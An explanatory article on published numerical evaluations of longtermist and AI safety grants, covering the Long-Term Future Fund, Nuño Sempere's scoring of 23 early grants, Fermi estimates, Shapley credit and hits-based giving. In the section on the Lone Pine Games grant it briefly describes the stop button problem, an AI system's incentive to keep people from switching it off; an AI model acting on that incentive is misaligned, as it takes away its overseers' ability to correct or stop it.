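# Published numerical evaluations of individual longtermist and AI safety grants

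## What these evaluations measure and who publishes them

Longtermist grants are donations that aim to improve the far future, chiefly by lowering existential risk, the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. AI safety grants, many of which are also longtermist, fund work to prevent harm from advanced AI systems. Funders usually explain such grants only in words or not at all. A handful of outside evaluators and fund managers have also published numbers, including scores, ratios comparing one grant with another, costs per year of research, and probabilities that a project reaches its goal.

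A small grant from 2019 illustrates what a numerical evaluation has to measure. That March, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) paid $39,000 to Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. The LTFF belonged to EA Funds, a group of grant funds in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out which uses of money and time do the most good. In *April 2019* (2019), EA Funds' public account of a round that gave $875,150 to 21 recipients, the fund manager Oliver Habryka quoted Miles's application. Miles wanted to show technically minded young people that AI safety is a real field with hard open problems and vacancies, give people in the field explanations they could pass on, and push himself towards becoming a researcher. Habryka noted that the channel averaged about 20,000 views a video and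 that nobody else he knew in the field had put comparable effort into the medium. He was "pretty confident that this grant is a good idea", but he didn't estimate what the $39,000 would achieve.

Views per dollar is easy to compute, but any popular video would score well on it, whatever its subject. Researchers per dollar is closer to Miles's first goal, but someone has to guess how many viewers change career because of a video. Longtermist funders ultimately care about the change in existential risk, which nobody can observe. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Nuño Sempere later scored the grant as more successful than expected, but still called its effect on the supply of researchers and donors uncertain and hard to measure. Every method in this field is a compromise between what an evaluator can count and what the funder wants.

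### The funders and the evaluators

The LTFF started in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (last updated November 1, 2026), it gave $5 million to $6 million in 100 to 200 grants each year through 2024, but only $1.2 million in 2025. Its managers announced in *Closing the LTFF* that they were stepping back and shutting the fund. EA Funds opened the Transformative AI Fund in its place in August 2026, and by November the new fund had not published any of its grants.

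Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until it announced its new name on November 18, 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), so evaluations of its older grants use the older name. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Manifund estimates that Coefficient Giving gave $409 million to AI safety in 2025, about 340 times what the LTFF gave that year, and expects it to give about $1 billion in 2026.

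Manifund, which Austin Chen founded in 2023, is a website where people post funding proposals in public. It moved $6 million in 2025 and $7.05 million in the first ten months of 2026. Part of that goes through regrantors, people who each receive a budget and spend it on their own judgement. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 such grants to 201 projects, worth $5.1 million. Regrantors often explain their grants in short comments. Richard Ngo's comment on a $100,000 grant to Apart Research, a research and training group, is one sentence long and gives a reason that nobody could check against a result.

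The main outside evaluator has been the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a nonprofit that Ozzie Gooen started in 2019. QURI maintained Guesstimate, a spreadsheet in which every cell can hold a probability distribution, and built Squiggle, a programming language for the same kind of calculation. Sempere worked there full-time on research for a few years. After about seven years, Gooen announced in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* that the institute would keep its main software running but do no new research and have no full-time employees. Its funders had included both the LTFF and Coefficient Giving, so QURI was judging the grants of organisations that paid for its work. This tie dates from the beginning, when the round that paid Miles also gave Gooen $70,000 for forecasting software. In his application, Gooen wrote that he hoped to set up estimation procedures for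 many projects, including his own. Sempere left out the grants where he saw a conflict of interest. That is a reasonable precaution for single grants, but it doesn't address the relationship with the fund as a whole.

Very few public evaluations of these grants exist. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported 327 LTFF grants, worth $12.16 million, for the period ending in April 2023 alone. Sempere's review of two earlier rounds scored 23 grants, but he published his reasoning for only two, mainly to avoid embarrassing the other grantees. He was surprised that neither the LTFF nor one of its large donors had already done such a review. These reviews have since become easier to do. In *Regranting in 2026*, Manifund reported asking Claude Cowork, an AI agent, to rank its past regrants, then including six of the agent's top eight in its own list of hits. A ranking doesn't show whether the first grant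 was worth twice as much as the eighth or a hundred times as much.

### Estimates, intervals and credit

Most of the published numbers are Fermi estimates, in which an evaluator splits an unknown quantity into factors, guesses each one and combines the guesses. For example, one could assume that the $39,000 Miles grant pays for a year of videos, that he makes ten, that each gets the 20,000 views Habryka mentioned, and that one view in 50,000 turns somebody into an alignment researcher. The grant would then produce four researchers from 200,000 views, at $9,750 each. The views per video are a real figure, but the number of videos and the conversion rate are invented for this example. Nearly all the uncertainty is in the conversion rate. If it were one in 500,000, the cost per researcher would rise to $97,500.

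Evaluators express that doubt with a 90% interval, such as "1 to 10", which is a range they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value. If the rate is between one view in 500,000 and one in 5,000, and the other factors stay fixed, the grant yields "0.4 to 40" researchers.

To specify how likely each value within an interval is, evaluators often use a lognormal distribution, a skewed distribution of positive values whose logarithms follow the normal bell curve. It suits Fermi estimates because multiplying uncertain factors amounts to adding their logarithms. Its long right tail pulls the mean, or expected value, above the median. With "0.4 to 40", the median is 4 researchers and the mean is about 10.7. Narrowing the range to "1.3 to 13" hardly changes the median but lowers the mean to about 5. So if two evaluators have the same median, the less certain one will report the higher mean.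 A difference between two published means may therefore come from the evaluators' confidence and have little to do with the grants, so the interval widths are worth checking first.

An evaluator can judge a grant ex ante, before anyone knows the outcome, or ex post, afterwards. A grant with a 10% chance of producing 40 researchers, and otherwise none, is worth four researchers ex ante but either 40 or zero ex post. An ex ante evaluation is the right way to assess a fund manager's judgement, but outsiders mostly have only enough information for an ex post one.

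Either way, the evaluator has to estimate what would have happened without the grant, because counterfactual value is the difference between that and what happened with it. EA Funds explained that in the 2019 round, the managers also recommended $28,000 to give copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length fan fiction about clear thinking, to winners of two mathematical olympiads. A private donor stepped in to fund the books before the Centre for Effective Altruism had decided whether to pay. If that donor would have paid anyway, the same students would have received the books with or without an LTFF grant. The grant's counterfactual value would have been the value of whatever the donor did with the $28,000 instead.

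Funders' counterfactual values need not add up to the total value produced. Suppose that Miles makes his ten videos only if both the LTFF and his supporters on Patreon, a subscription site, pay him. If either stopped paying, he would make none, so each has a counterfactual value of ten videos, and the two values add up to 20. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides the credit so that the shares add up to the actual total. Each funder's share is the average of what it adds across every order in which the funders could arrive. Here, whichever funder arrives first adds nothing and the second adds ten, so each gets five. If either funder alone would have been enough, both counterfactual values drop to zero, while the Shapley values stay at five each.

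The right figure depends on its use. A fund choosing its next grant needs the counterfactual value, taking other funders' plans as fixed. Anyone adding up what several funders achieved needs to divide the credit, or the same videos will be counted in every fund's total. Sempere raised this point about Miles, whose Patreon income of about $12,000 a year reduces the LTFF's share of the credit.

Some evaluators estimate how much a grant reduces existential risk in basis points. One basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, such as a fall in risk from 10% to 9.99%. With eight billion people alive, one basis point of extinction risk corresponds to 800,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations. A funder willing to pay $100 million per basis point would need the Miles grant to reduce risk by 0.00039 basis points. No instrument could detect a change that small, so evaluators have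 to calculate these figures by multiplication.

### Why most grants can fail

Many of these funders expect most of their grants to achieve little. Holden Karnofsky argued for this approach in a 2016 essay on "hits-based giving" for Open Philanthropy. In his example, one $1 million grant is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths, and another has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of accomplishing nothing. A funder who cares only about expected value should have no preference between them, because both prevent 500 deaths in expectation. Karnofsky suspected that much of the best philanthropy looks like the second grant, and he was open to work that was more than 90% likely to fail. He cited the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which helped to set off the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of the contraceptive pill. He acknowledged that such lists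 may suffer from survivorship bias.

Ten risky grants cost $10 million and, on average, produce one success and prevent 5,000 deaths. That is $2,000 per death prevented, the same as the safe grant, even though on average nine of the ten achieve nothing. If the one success prevents 20,000 deaths instead, the risky grants are four times as cost-effective as the safe one. But if the ten grants are independent, there is a 35% chance that all of them fail, even if the fund made no mistake.

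A fund that practises hits-based giving is hard to evaluate from its record, because bad grantmakers also have mostly failures. The share of grants that succeed doesn't distinguish a bold fund from a careless one. The size of the successes could, but large ones are rare, and a small fund may go years without any. Habryka, writing about another grant in the EA Funds report, expected impact to follow a heavy-tailed distribution, probably lognormal, in which a few cases account for much of the total. He took this as a reason to put more money behind one's best guesses, but conceded that it helps only if one can identify the best cases in advance, and that he had trouble bounding his own uncertainty there. His concession seems central, because hits-based giving justifies a portfolio full of failures only when the funder has some skill at picking grants, and an evaluation should test that skill.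 The LTFF's successor, EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, promises money that is "early-stage, fast, and tolerant of failure", so evaluators will face the same difficulty with it.

### Grant, project, organisation, programme

A published figure may refer to a grant, a project, an organisation or a programme, and their values can differ widely. The value of a grant is the difference that one sum of money made. A project is the work itself, such as a year of Miles's videos, regardless of who paid for it. An organisation's value covers everything it does. A programme is an activity that an organisation repeats with new participants, such as AI Safety Camp, which brings aspiring researchers together for short projects and received $25,000 in the same 2019 round.

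In the EA Funds report, Habryka's opinion of a grantee or its project could differ widely from his opinion of the grant. He considered the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment research group, one of the most competent teams in the field, but recommended only $50,000 for it because its finances were solid and an extra dollar would do less there. He had serious doubts about the future of the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning and had lost its founding staff, but it received $150,000, the largest grant of the round, partly because it might otherwise have had to let go a significant part of its staff. Alex Turner, a doctoral student, received $30,000. Habryka thought Turner's line of research was very unlikely to bring much progress on the core problems, but wanted to support the way Turner went about learning the field.

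The most common mistake is to treat an organisation's average results per dollar as the value of the next grant. For example, a group that produces 50 good papers a year on a $5 million budget averages ten papers per million dollars. But if it has already hired the best people it can find, the next million may add only two papers.

The methods in the following sections value different things. Sempere started from a list of LTFF grants but mostly scored projects, because he looked at what the recipients produced. Fund managers' verdicts concern their own grants. Pairwise comparisons also concern grants, with an evaluator stating each grant's value as a multiple of another's. Evaluators who multiply estimates along a path to impact have mostly valued organisations, namely GovAI, which studies AI governance, and ALLFED, which works on feeding people after a global catastrophe. The Center for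 AI Safety, a research and field-building nonprofit, values programmes in quality-adjusted research years, which are years of safety research weighted by factors such as the researcher's ability and the work's relevance. Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes, which are minutes of video watched, weighted for audience, fidelity and message, measure the value of projects like Miles's channel. The forecasting company FutureSearch comes closest to valuing the grant itself, by estimating the chance of a named outcome at different levels of funding.

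## Scoring 23 early Long-Term Future Fund grants against expectations

In June 2021, Sempere assessed whether grants from two early LTFF rounds, November 2018 and April 2019, had gone as well as the funder had hoped. The recipients had by then had at least two years to produce something. For each recipient, he briefly searched Google and two forums where many people in this field post their work, LessWrong and the EA Forum. He then put the grant in one of five categories, four for degrees of success and one for grants on which he had found very little. He consulted few other people because he wanted most of the value of a full evaluation in a fraction of the time.

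When a reader asked whose expectations he meant, he replied that he had judged each grant by whether it achieved the purpose stated in the fund's rationale or, if the plan had changed, something similarly valuable. The baseline is therefore the rationale the fund managers wrote when they made each grant.

### What the managers had written

The Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2018* (2018) gives one or two short paragraphs to each of five grants, worth $95,500 in total. The managers had rushed the round to finish before the end-of-year giving season. They gave $21,000 to a summer school on AI safety, confident that the organisers would run it well, and $4,500 to an informal meeting on AI safety after a big machine learning conference, provided the organisers decided to go ahead. An evaluator can check whether the school was run well and whether the meeting took place. The managers also gave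 $10,000 to Ought, a nonprofit that tries to put alignment ideas into practice, although they thought it needed staff more than money. Part of the aim was to show other applicants what kind of organisation the fund liked, and the grant could achieve that even if Ought did nothing useful with the money.

In April 2019 the length of each explanation depended on how much time the manager had. Matt Wage wrote two sentences on a $26,250 grant for a one-day biosecurity summit, while Habryka wrote several pages on the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). Another manager, Alex Zhu, recommended $30,000 each for three independent researchers because he found their directions promising and learned a lot whenever he talked to them, and he added that researchers at MIRI would assess the quality of their work. For one $20,000 research grant, Habryka saw "some significant probability" that the recipient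 would develop into an excellent generalist researcher, and it's hard to think of a result that would contradict that prediction.

Sempere's categories put different kinds of outcomes on one scale, so a grant could do "as well as expected" because a summit took place, because CFAR kept its staff, or because a researcher had good ideas that only MIRI saw.

### The scores

Sempere sorted the 23 grants as follows.

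| Category | Money | Share of money | Grants | Share of grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | $178,500 | 22% | 6 | 26% |
| As successful as expected | $147,250 | 18% | 5 | 22% |
| Less successful than hoped | $80,000 | 10% | 3 | 13% |
| Not successful | $110,000 | 14% | 3 | 13% |
| Very little information | $287,900 | 36% | 6 | 26% |
| Total | $803,650 | 100% | 23 | 100% |

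Sempere left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of perceived conflicts of interest. Gooen had suggested the review and had received $90,000 in the two rounds, so his grants were presumably among the five. The Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020) also reports a $41,337 grant to Sempere for a year of research, some of it with Gooen. Sempere was probably still working on that grant when he published his review.

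The scored and excluded grants total 28, two more than the LTFF funded in these rounds. The count would be right if Sempere included two April recommendations that private donors ended up funding, although his dollar total would then be $20,000 too low. If he scored those two, a success with either would reflect well on the managers' judgement, but the fund's money would not have contributed to it.

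What share of the grants succeeded? It depends on what one does with the six unknowns and on whether meeting expectations is enough.

| What counts as success | By number | By money |
|---|---|---|
| As expected or better, unknowns count as failures | 11 of 23 (48%) | 41% |
| As expected or better, unknowns left out | 11 of 17 (65%) | 63% |
| As expected or better, unknowns count as successes | 17 of 23 (74%) | 76% |
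| Better than expected only, unknowns count as failures | 6 of 23 (26%) | 22% |
| Better than expected only, unknowns left out | 6 of 17 (35%) | 35% |

Sempere wrote of "a 30 to 40% success rate" and said that part of him found it disappointing. He didn't show the calculation. Of the definitions in the table, only the last gives a figure in his range, whether measured by number of grants or by money. That definition is strict, because a grant that did exactly what the fund had paid for counts as a failure. His figure is comparable to another funder's success rate only if that funder was equally strict.

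The range by money is wider than the range by number mostly because of the $150,000 grant to CFAR. The LTFF had published every amount, so some verdicts can be worked out by elimination. If Sempere used the published amounts, the CFAR grant must be among the unknowns. The best category totals $178,500, but $39,000 of that went to Miles, which leaves only $139,500, and the other three scored categories are each smaller than $150,000. CFAR can't be among the five excluded grants either, because no four others add up to the $45,000 that would remain. Without CFAR, the share of money that met expectations lies between 50% and 71%, almost the same as the range by number.

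The largest grant in the two rounds went to CFAR, a well-known organisation, but ended up under "very little information". Habryka had recommended it partly so that CFAR wouldn't have to let staff go, and a web search is a poor way to find out whether a grant prevented dismissals.

### Robert Miles

Sempere explained two of the verdicts in public, and these can be compared with what the managers wrote in 2019. According to EA Funds, Habryka cared less about the size of Miles's audience than about who was in it and what they heard. He liked that Miles presented alignment as a technical problem in computer science and kept it out of politics. He also noted that Miles discussed with researchers which concepts needed better explanations, and that he didn't chase views at the expense of accuracy. Habryka also hoped that Miles would help other organisations make videos.

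Most of the evidence Sempere found was about views. In the two years after the grant, Miles made nine videos, which averaged 107,000 views each (963,000 in total), compared with about 20,000 at the time of the grant. Sempere put the cost at 7 cents a view, assuming one grant a year, and called this very cheap. His inputs don't quite produce that figure. One grant of $39,000 comes to 4 cents a view, and two come to 8 cents. Adding two years of Patreon income raises these to 6.5 and 10.6 cents. The error doesn't change his conclusion, because he thought even 30 cents a view would be cheap, and the videos would have reached that only if they had cost $289,000.

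The missing counterfactual matters more. Miles was already making videos before the LTFF paid him, and his audience might have grown anyway. If he would have made six of the nine videos without the grant, the $39,000 bought three videos and 321,000 views, at 12 cents per view. If he would have made all nine, it bought no extra views, though it may have bought better videos.

The extra views also do little to settle how many researchers the videos produced. With the invented conversion rates used earlier for this grant, between one viewer in 500,000 and one in 5,000, the yield rises from "0.4 to 40" researchers to "1.9 to 193". Both ends of the range rise almost fivefold, but the top is still a hundred times the bottom. Sempere recognised that how many viewers became researchers was the deciding factor, and gave the grant his highest score anyway. The score is reasonable if it describes the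 channel, which did much better than any published prediction. (A 2025 estimate, discussed later, values the channel by minutes watched.) The verdict does not cover Miles's own wish to become a technical researcher.

### The Kocherga community hub

The second example is a $50,000 grant to Vyacheslav Matyukhin for Kocherga, a Moscow meeting place for people interested in effective altruism and rationality, the practice of clear thinking. Kocherga was an anti-café, where customers pay for their time and get free tea and biscuits. According to EA Funds, Habryka described it as financially self-sustaining, with events for roughly 100 people a week. He wasn't aware of any major insights or unusually talented people from the group, but thought the language barrier might explain this. He expected most of the intellectual progress he could judge to happen in English, so he hoped above all that the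 grant would help Russian talent and ideas reach the groups already working on the long-term future.

Kocherga's finances were weaker than Habryka made them sound. In *Rationalist Community Hub in Moscow*, Matyukhin (2018) reported monthly costs of about $8,700, revenue of $6,000 to $9,000, and losses of $1,000 to $3,000. He had covered most of the losses from his savings and had perhaps two or three months of cash left. In the application that Habryka quoted, Matyukhin also asked for help with current expenses until Kocherga became profitable. At the 2018 rate of loss, $50,000 would have kept Kocherga open for 17 to 50 months if he spent it on nothing else. But he also wanted to hire two more people, improve the workshops and create a model for new communities in other countries.

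Sempere found the grant hard to judge without knowing Russian, so he asked Matyukhin. Matyukhin replied that the money had kept Kocherga running until 2020 and that it had supported itself since then. It had moved everything to Zoom and was holding 8 to 12 events a week, with about 100 to 120 registrations. Sempere concluded that the case for Kocherga was much the same as three years earlier and scored the grant "as successful as expected".

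The score is fair if the managers expected Kocherga to survive, but generous if they expected the growth described in the application, because attendance had hardly changed. The published verdict contains no evidence about whether Habryka's main hope, a flow of people and ideas out of Russia, was met. The fund had also described the project as an "offline community hub", but it had been online for about a year when Sempere scored it. The pandemic was not Matyukhin's fault, but a score against expectations doesn't account separately for bad luck.

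The timing of the evaluation matters too. Matyukhin later wrote that the venue had closed during the pandemic and that the project had continued online for two years. The project mostly ended when he left the country after the war in Ukraine began, and he eventually archived the website. A reviewer in 2023 might well have given a lower score. But Matyukhin also later posted an introduction to Squiggle Hub, QURI's platform for sharing estimates written in Squiggle. That looks like a small example of what Habryka had hoped for, though there is no way to tell whether the grant contributed.

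### Surprise and value

Excluding the unknowns, six grants did better than expected, five did as expected and six did worse. One reader of the review took this balance as a sign that the managers had a good sense of how their grants would turn out. Predicting outcomes is a different skill from choosing valuable grants. For example, a manager who expected little from a weak portfolio, and got little, would get the same scores.

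The categories also don't show how large the successes were. Suppose the managers expected one unit of value from each of the 17 grants with a known outcome, and that each pleasant surprise yielded 1.5 units, each grant that met expectations one unit, each disappointment half a unit, and each failure nothing. The total would be 15.5 units. If one of the six surprises had yielded 100 units instead, the total would be 114, more than seven times as much, but the table would be the same. For a fund that relies on rare, large successes, such a table leaves out most of the result.

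One reader wanted an extra category for enormous successes, and suggested that Roam Research, which makes note-taking software, might belong in it. Roam's $20,000 grant was in the November 2019 round, after the two rounds that Sempere reviewed (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019). Sempere agreed with the criticism, and said that not considering total value was one of the things he liked least about his review.

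"Expected" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to a grant's expected value or to its most likely outcome. Of ten grants like the risky one in Karnofsky's example, on average nine achieve nothing and so fall short of their expected value. But achieving nothing is also the most likely outcome of each grant, so by that standard nine go as expected and one does far better. An evaluator could report the same portfolio as 90% failures or as free of failures. Sempere instead compared each grant with the purpose stated in its write-up, which is usually the outcome the manager hoped for.

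This may be why people drew different conclusions about risk from the same scores. Sempere thought a success rate of 30% to 40% might mean the fund was taking about the right amount of risk. Another reader's first reaction was that such positive results must mean it was taking too little. Neither view follows from the table. Eleven of the 23 grants met or beat expectations, whereas only about two would be expected to succeed if the fund had aimed only for rare hits with a 10% chance each. But most of those 11 may only have done what their recipients had promised, which is little evidence of whether any of them was a hit.

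Sempere noticed that people who had already done the kind of work they proposed did significantly better. In the discussion he added that conferences and workshops had generally succeeded, and that the researchers with less to show seemed to have had vaguer plans. He admitted he might be calling those plans vague because the research hadn't worked out. Gooen, who had read the full version, found few surprises in it and thought regular readers of the two forums could have guessed most of the verdicts.

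### Grants that left no trace

At first Sempere was inclined to treat grants as failures if he couldn't find anything about them. When he followed up on some of them, he found that several had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. Zhu's three research grants show how this can happen, since Zhu had arranged for MIRI's researchers to judge the work and had said nothing about publication.

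Finding nothing about a grant is still some evidence that it failed. Sempere argued in a later discussion that projects mostly fail quietly, while somebody usually writes a post about a success. Suppose that 60% of grants succeed, and that a quick search finds something for 85% of the successes but only 60% of the failures. The search would then find nothing for 25% of all grants, close to the 26% in his table, and 36% of those grants would be successes. About two of the six unknowns would therefore be successes, for a total of 13 in 23 grants, or 57%. These inputs are made up, but any plausible set will give a figure between the extremes of 48% and 74%, probably in the lower half of that range.

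Another participant in that discussion accepted the reasoning but wanted a different standard for what an evaluator says about a named person. Someone who was funded to write a book and never produced one might have fallen ill, so the participant thought the evaluator should write that it is unclear what happened, whatever they privately suspect. The participant was less cautious about judging a whole round, and thought it would be fair to think worse of a fund if seven out of ten grants had no visible results.

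### Expectations reconstructed two years later

Sempere reconstructed the expectations from the write-ups after looking up what the grantees had done. Someone working in that order may interpret a vague sentence to fit the outcome. He also didn't have the applications, and says he sometimes found the managers' reasoning opaque. A few numerical forecasts made when the grants were awarded would have helped. The managers could have asked the sort of question that Gooen proposed for a forecasting community, which the Long-Term Future Fund paid him $20,000 to start in the first of these rounds. One of his sample questions was how many people would change their plans because of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity.

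Their write-ups do record how confident they were, which an evaluator could use. EA Funds records that Habryka was "pretty confident" about Miles, recommended the $20,000 research grant with more hesitation than most, and felt least confident about a $10,000 grant for self-study. If the grants he felt sure of did better than the ones he doubted, that would be direct evidence of skill at picking grants. The private verdicts may show whether they did. The two public ones don't, because Habryka was confident about both Miles and Kocherga, and both did at least as well as expected.

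Even a perfect review of these rounds might be a poor guide to later ones. The fund had already changed once before them, since its first manager, Nick Beckstead, had given mostly to established organisations. Readers told Sempere that it had changed again by 2021, and he passed on the warning. The grant lists support this. In April 2019, $250,000 of the $875,150 granted went to CFAR, MIRI and Ought as unrestricted donations, but the fund listed no such donation in November 2020. By then two new managers, Adam Gleave and Asya Bergal, were writing up grants, and the fund had three times as many applications as in the previous round. The sample is also small. If the 17 grants with known outcomes were a random sample from a long series, 11 successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 41% to 83%.

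### Errors and private verdicts

In *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, Sempere later estimated that his LTFF review had contained two significant mistakes and about six minor ones "out of 24 grants", although his table has 23. His similar review of ten prize-winning forum posts had significant errors in at least three. He gave these figures as a reason not to rely on his new evaluations, but he didn't say which grants he had got wrong. If each significant mistake misclassified a grant as a success or a failure, the true count could be from 9 to 13 successes in 23, or 39% to 57%. That range doesn't account for the grants whose outcomes were unknown.

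Outsiders can't correct 21 of the 23 verdicts, because those are private. Sempere (2021), in *What should the norms around privacy and evaluation in the EA community be?*, set out five options, from publishing every evaluation to publishing only the summary. He chose to publish the summary and two examples, one about a fairly public figure and one about a person whose permission he had asked. He worried that researchers who had produced nothing might already feel bad about it, and that a public verdict could lead others to treat them poorly. He thought most of them had taken a reasonable risk that didn't succeed. He also considered his evaluations speculative, and a mistake would hurt the person evaluated far more than it would hurt anyone else.

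His error count strengthens that last reason. He made two significant mistakes in evaluating 24 grants, so about one in 12 of the people named could have found a seriously wrong judgement of their work online. Others added that public verdicts might discourage future applicants, particularly those with speculative projects. The Long-Term Future Fund had heard the same complaint about its own grant reports.

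The argument for withholding verdicts is much weaker for organisations. Sempere himself thought it was generally acceptable to evaluate organisations publicly, so by his own rule he could have published his verdicts on MIRI, CFAR and Ought, which had received $300,000 between them in the two rounds. Habryka had already publicly expressed doubts about CFAR when he recommended its grant. The summary also protects individuals less than it seems to. Three smaller grants have amounts that aren't round thousands, so anyone with the fund's lists can use the exact category totals to work out which category each is in. It is only by luck that none of the three is in the two categories for disappointing results.

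People suggested other arrangements, such as letting each grantee veto publication, and one 2019 grantee offered to have their verdict made public. The Long-Term Future Fund had meanwhile made a grant of up to $40,000 to a doctoral student who didn't want a personal report. It kept the student's name private but asked Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher with no ties to the fund, to look at the grant, and reported that he thought it was clearly good enough to fund. An evaluator could similarly have an independent person check a sample of private verdicts and publish how many held up. Sempere showed his full document to some of the fund's current managers, and some of them told him it was at least somewhat useful.

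## What fund managers have said about their own grants

Fund managers have much better evidence about their grants than outsiders relying on public information, because they hold the applications and progress reports and can ask recipients what happened. But they also have a stake in how those grants are judged, and they rarely evaluate a particular grant publicly until someone challenges them about it.

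### The Lone Pine Games grant

In July 2022 the LTFF gave Lone Pine Games $100,000 to develop and market a video game about the stop button problem. The problem is that an AI system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to keep people from switching it off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. The game was meant to explain this to the public and to people working in science and engineering.

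Almost two years later, Nicolae (2024), in *Review of Past Grants*, searched online for the game and found no mention of it beyond the fund's own entry. The company had released and then abandoned one earlier game, a city-building simulator called NewCity. Nicolae doubted that even a decent game would have justified the money, because Robert Miles had already explained the problem in two videos in 2017 and $100,000 could have saved 20 to 30 children's lives. Nicolae also claimed to have found numerous other cases, many worse, but described only this one in detail because the recipient was a company and not a person.

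The fund manager who was the grant's primary evaluator agreed in the discussion that the grant looked bad in retrospect and said he probably wouldn't make it today. He was presumably Habryka, since he mentioned his own years at Lightcone Infrastructure, which Habryka runs. He still thought games were a promising way to explain safety ideas, and said that producing nothing was the default outcome for almost any early-stage project of this kind. He estimated that $100,000 pays a competent software engineer for two to five months at market rates, and said he had wasted many engineering years himself on work that failed.

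He also noted that the managers made the grant at the peak of a funding boom, driven partly by money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, when good opportunities were hard to find. The fund's figures fit this account. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, its former chair Asya Bergal counts 211 applications and 34 grants in 2020, and 878 applications and 263 grants in the year from March 2022. The share of applications funded rose from 16% to 30% while the number of applications quadrupled, so unless the applications had become much better, the managers had become less selective.

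These comments don't show whether the grant was a mistake when the managers made it. "Bad in retrospect" describes the outcome, and "below today's bar" partly reflects how much money the fund has now. One commenter did address the original decision, guessing that the game hadn't deserved to pass even the 2022 bar. A critic in the same discussion complained that if managers expect most grants to fail, no failure ever counts as a mistake, and the fund can't learn from its failures.

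Another commenter had a good answer to that complaint. Hits-based giving is a reason to gamble on whether a game goes viral or changes anyone's mind, but whether a paid developer produces a game at all should be far more predictable. Delivery is also much easier to evaluate because, unlike a hit, it should be common. If a manager expects eight of ten content creators to deliver and only three do, the chance of a result that bad through bad luck alone is less than one in a thousand.

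A fund manager said that grantees sign an agreement on how they will use the money and send a progress report every six months. Lone Pine Games had no staged payment schedule. The manager thought staging might have been a good idea and would try to tie payments to concrete criteria for a similar grant in future, although agreeing on the criteria could easily double the time an application takes. The fund's agreements often allow it to reclaim money if progress is unsatisfactory. The manager was nervous about using that clause unless both sides had defined satisfactory progress in advance, but was more comfortable using it against someone who had spent the money on something else.

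A commenter suggested that the developer should have done at least about 0.4 to 0.5 years of full-time work. The manager believed that the developer had worked the hours they committed to, but there is still no public account of what the developer made or why the work stopped.

Managers sometimes defend risky grants by what they can learn from them. In *Our grantmaking process*, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, where several LTFF managers also work, makes this argument for the first grant to Miles. It says the managers wanted to find out whether explainer videos could have an impact, at a time when other funders were sceptical. The game grant could have taught them something similar about games, but the game was not finished, so they learned mostly about one developer.

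### Universal Paperclips

Commenters on *Review of Past Grants* discussed an earlier game, Universal Paperclips, in which the player is an AI that makes paperclips, with ever fewer limits on what it turns into them. The game succeeded by ordinary standards, with more than 450,000 players in its first 11 days. One sceptical commenter called it a good game that conveyed the core ideas faithfully, but saw almost no traceable long-term effect. The commenter didn't know of anyone who had gone into technical safety work because of it, or of any policy win or significant piece of writing that had built on it.

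Another commenter knew several people who had come across safety ideas through the game, and guessed that it was very likely worth more than $100,000. The commenter expected one or two people to mention the game if Open Philanthropy added a question about it to its survey. A third person had played the game 6 to 12 months before reading *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI. They thought the game had made the book easier to absorb, but credited the book with changing their priorities.

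Nobody disputed the number of players. A total value of $100,000 would come to 22 cents for each of the 450,000, and one extra researcher could account for all of it. No survey of players could reliably find one person in 450,000, so the proposal to ask people already in the field is more sensible, though it would still miss small influences. One commenter compared the game to advertising, which companies spend vast sums on although hardly anyone can name a decision that a single advert caused. The sceptic compared it to Miles's videos, which some people do credit for their decision to work on AI safety, even though one of his introductory videos had only about 150,000 views after two years.

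Even if the higher valuation is right, it only weakly supports the Lone Pine Games grant. A professor of game design made Universal Paperclips, and the sceptic expected most applicants to make worse games or leave them unfinished. If Universal Paperclips was worth $100,000, and a new developer had a 5% chance of matching it and would otherwise achieve nothing, a grant of only $5,000 would be justified. For the actual grant to break even, Universal Paperclips would have to be worth $2 million.

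The comparison with children's lives produces numbers that are even harder to check. At 800,000 expected deaths per basis point of extinction risk, saving 25 lives is equivalent to lowering the risk by about 0.00003 basis points. It is easy to imagine a game doing that, but as the critic pointed out, it is just as easy to imagine a game raising the risk because people hear that a charity paid for it and stop taking the whole subject seriously. An expected-value calculation that includes only the possible benefit will always favour the grant.

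### Scores and the funding bar

The LTFF's managers have long relied on votes. They chose the April 2019 grants by a mixture of independent voting and discussion, according to *Long-Term Future Fund* (2019). In later rounds they scored applications and funded those above a threshold that depended on the fund's finances. In August 2023 they tried to show donors where the threshold was. *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* lists fictional but representative grants that the managers might make, depending on how much they raised over the following six months. They could fund grants further down the list if they raised more.

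These examples are the right thing to show a donor, and they give a good idea of what an extra donation buys. Later examples range from $6,000 for a weekend project on replacing parts of neural networks with readable programs to $175,000 for three years of doctoral work. They describe the plan and the applicant's record, such as published papers or a community group's growth from 20 members to more than 250. They don't estimate how likely the project is to succeed or what would follow if it did. The managers also didn't mark which examples they had accepted, and a reader asked them to.

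The managers' scores are not estimates of impact. They have no unit, so a grant with twice the score of another doesn't necessarily do twice as much good, and adding up the scores wouldn't give the value of a round. Any scale with a maximum also understates how much the best grants differ. If the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the bar for funding is 6, a grant that does a hundred times as much good as one at the bar can still score only 10. Averaging makes this worse for unusual projects. If one manager sees a small chance of a huge success and gives a 9, while two colleagues see nothing special and each give a 3, the average is 5 and the project isn't funded, though it would have been with three 6s.

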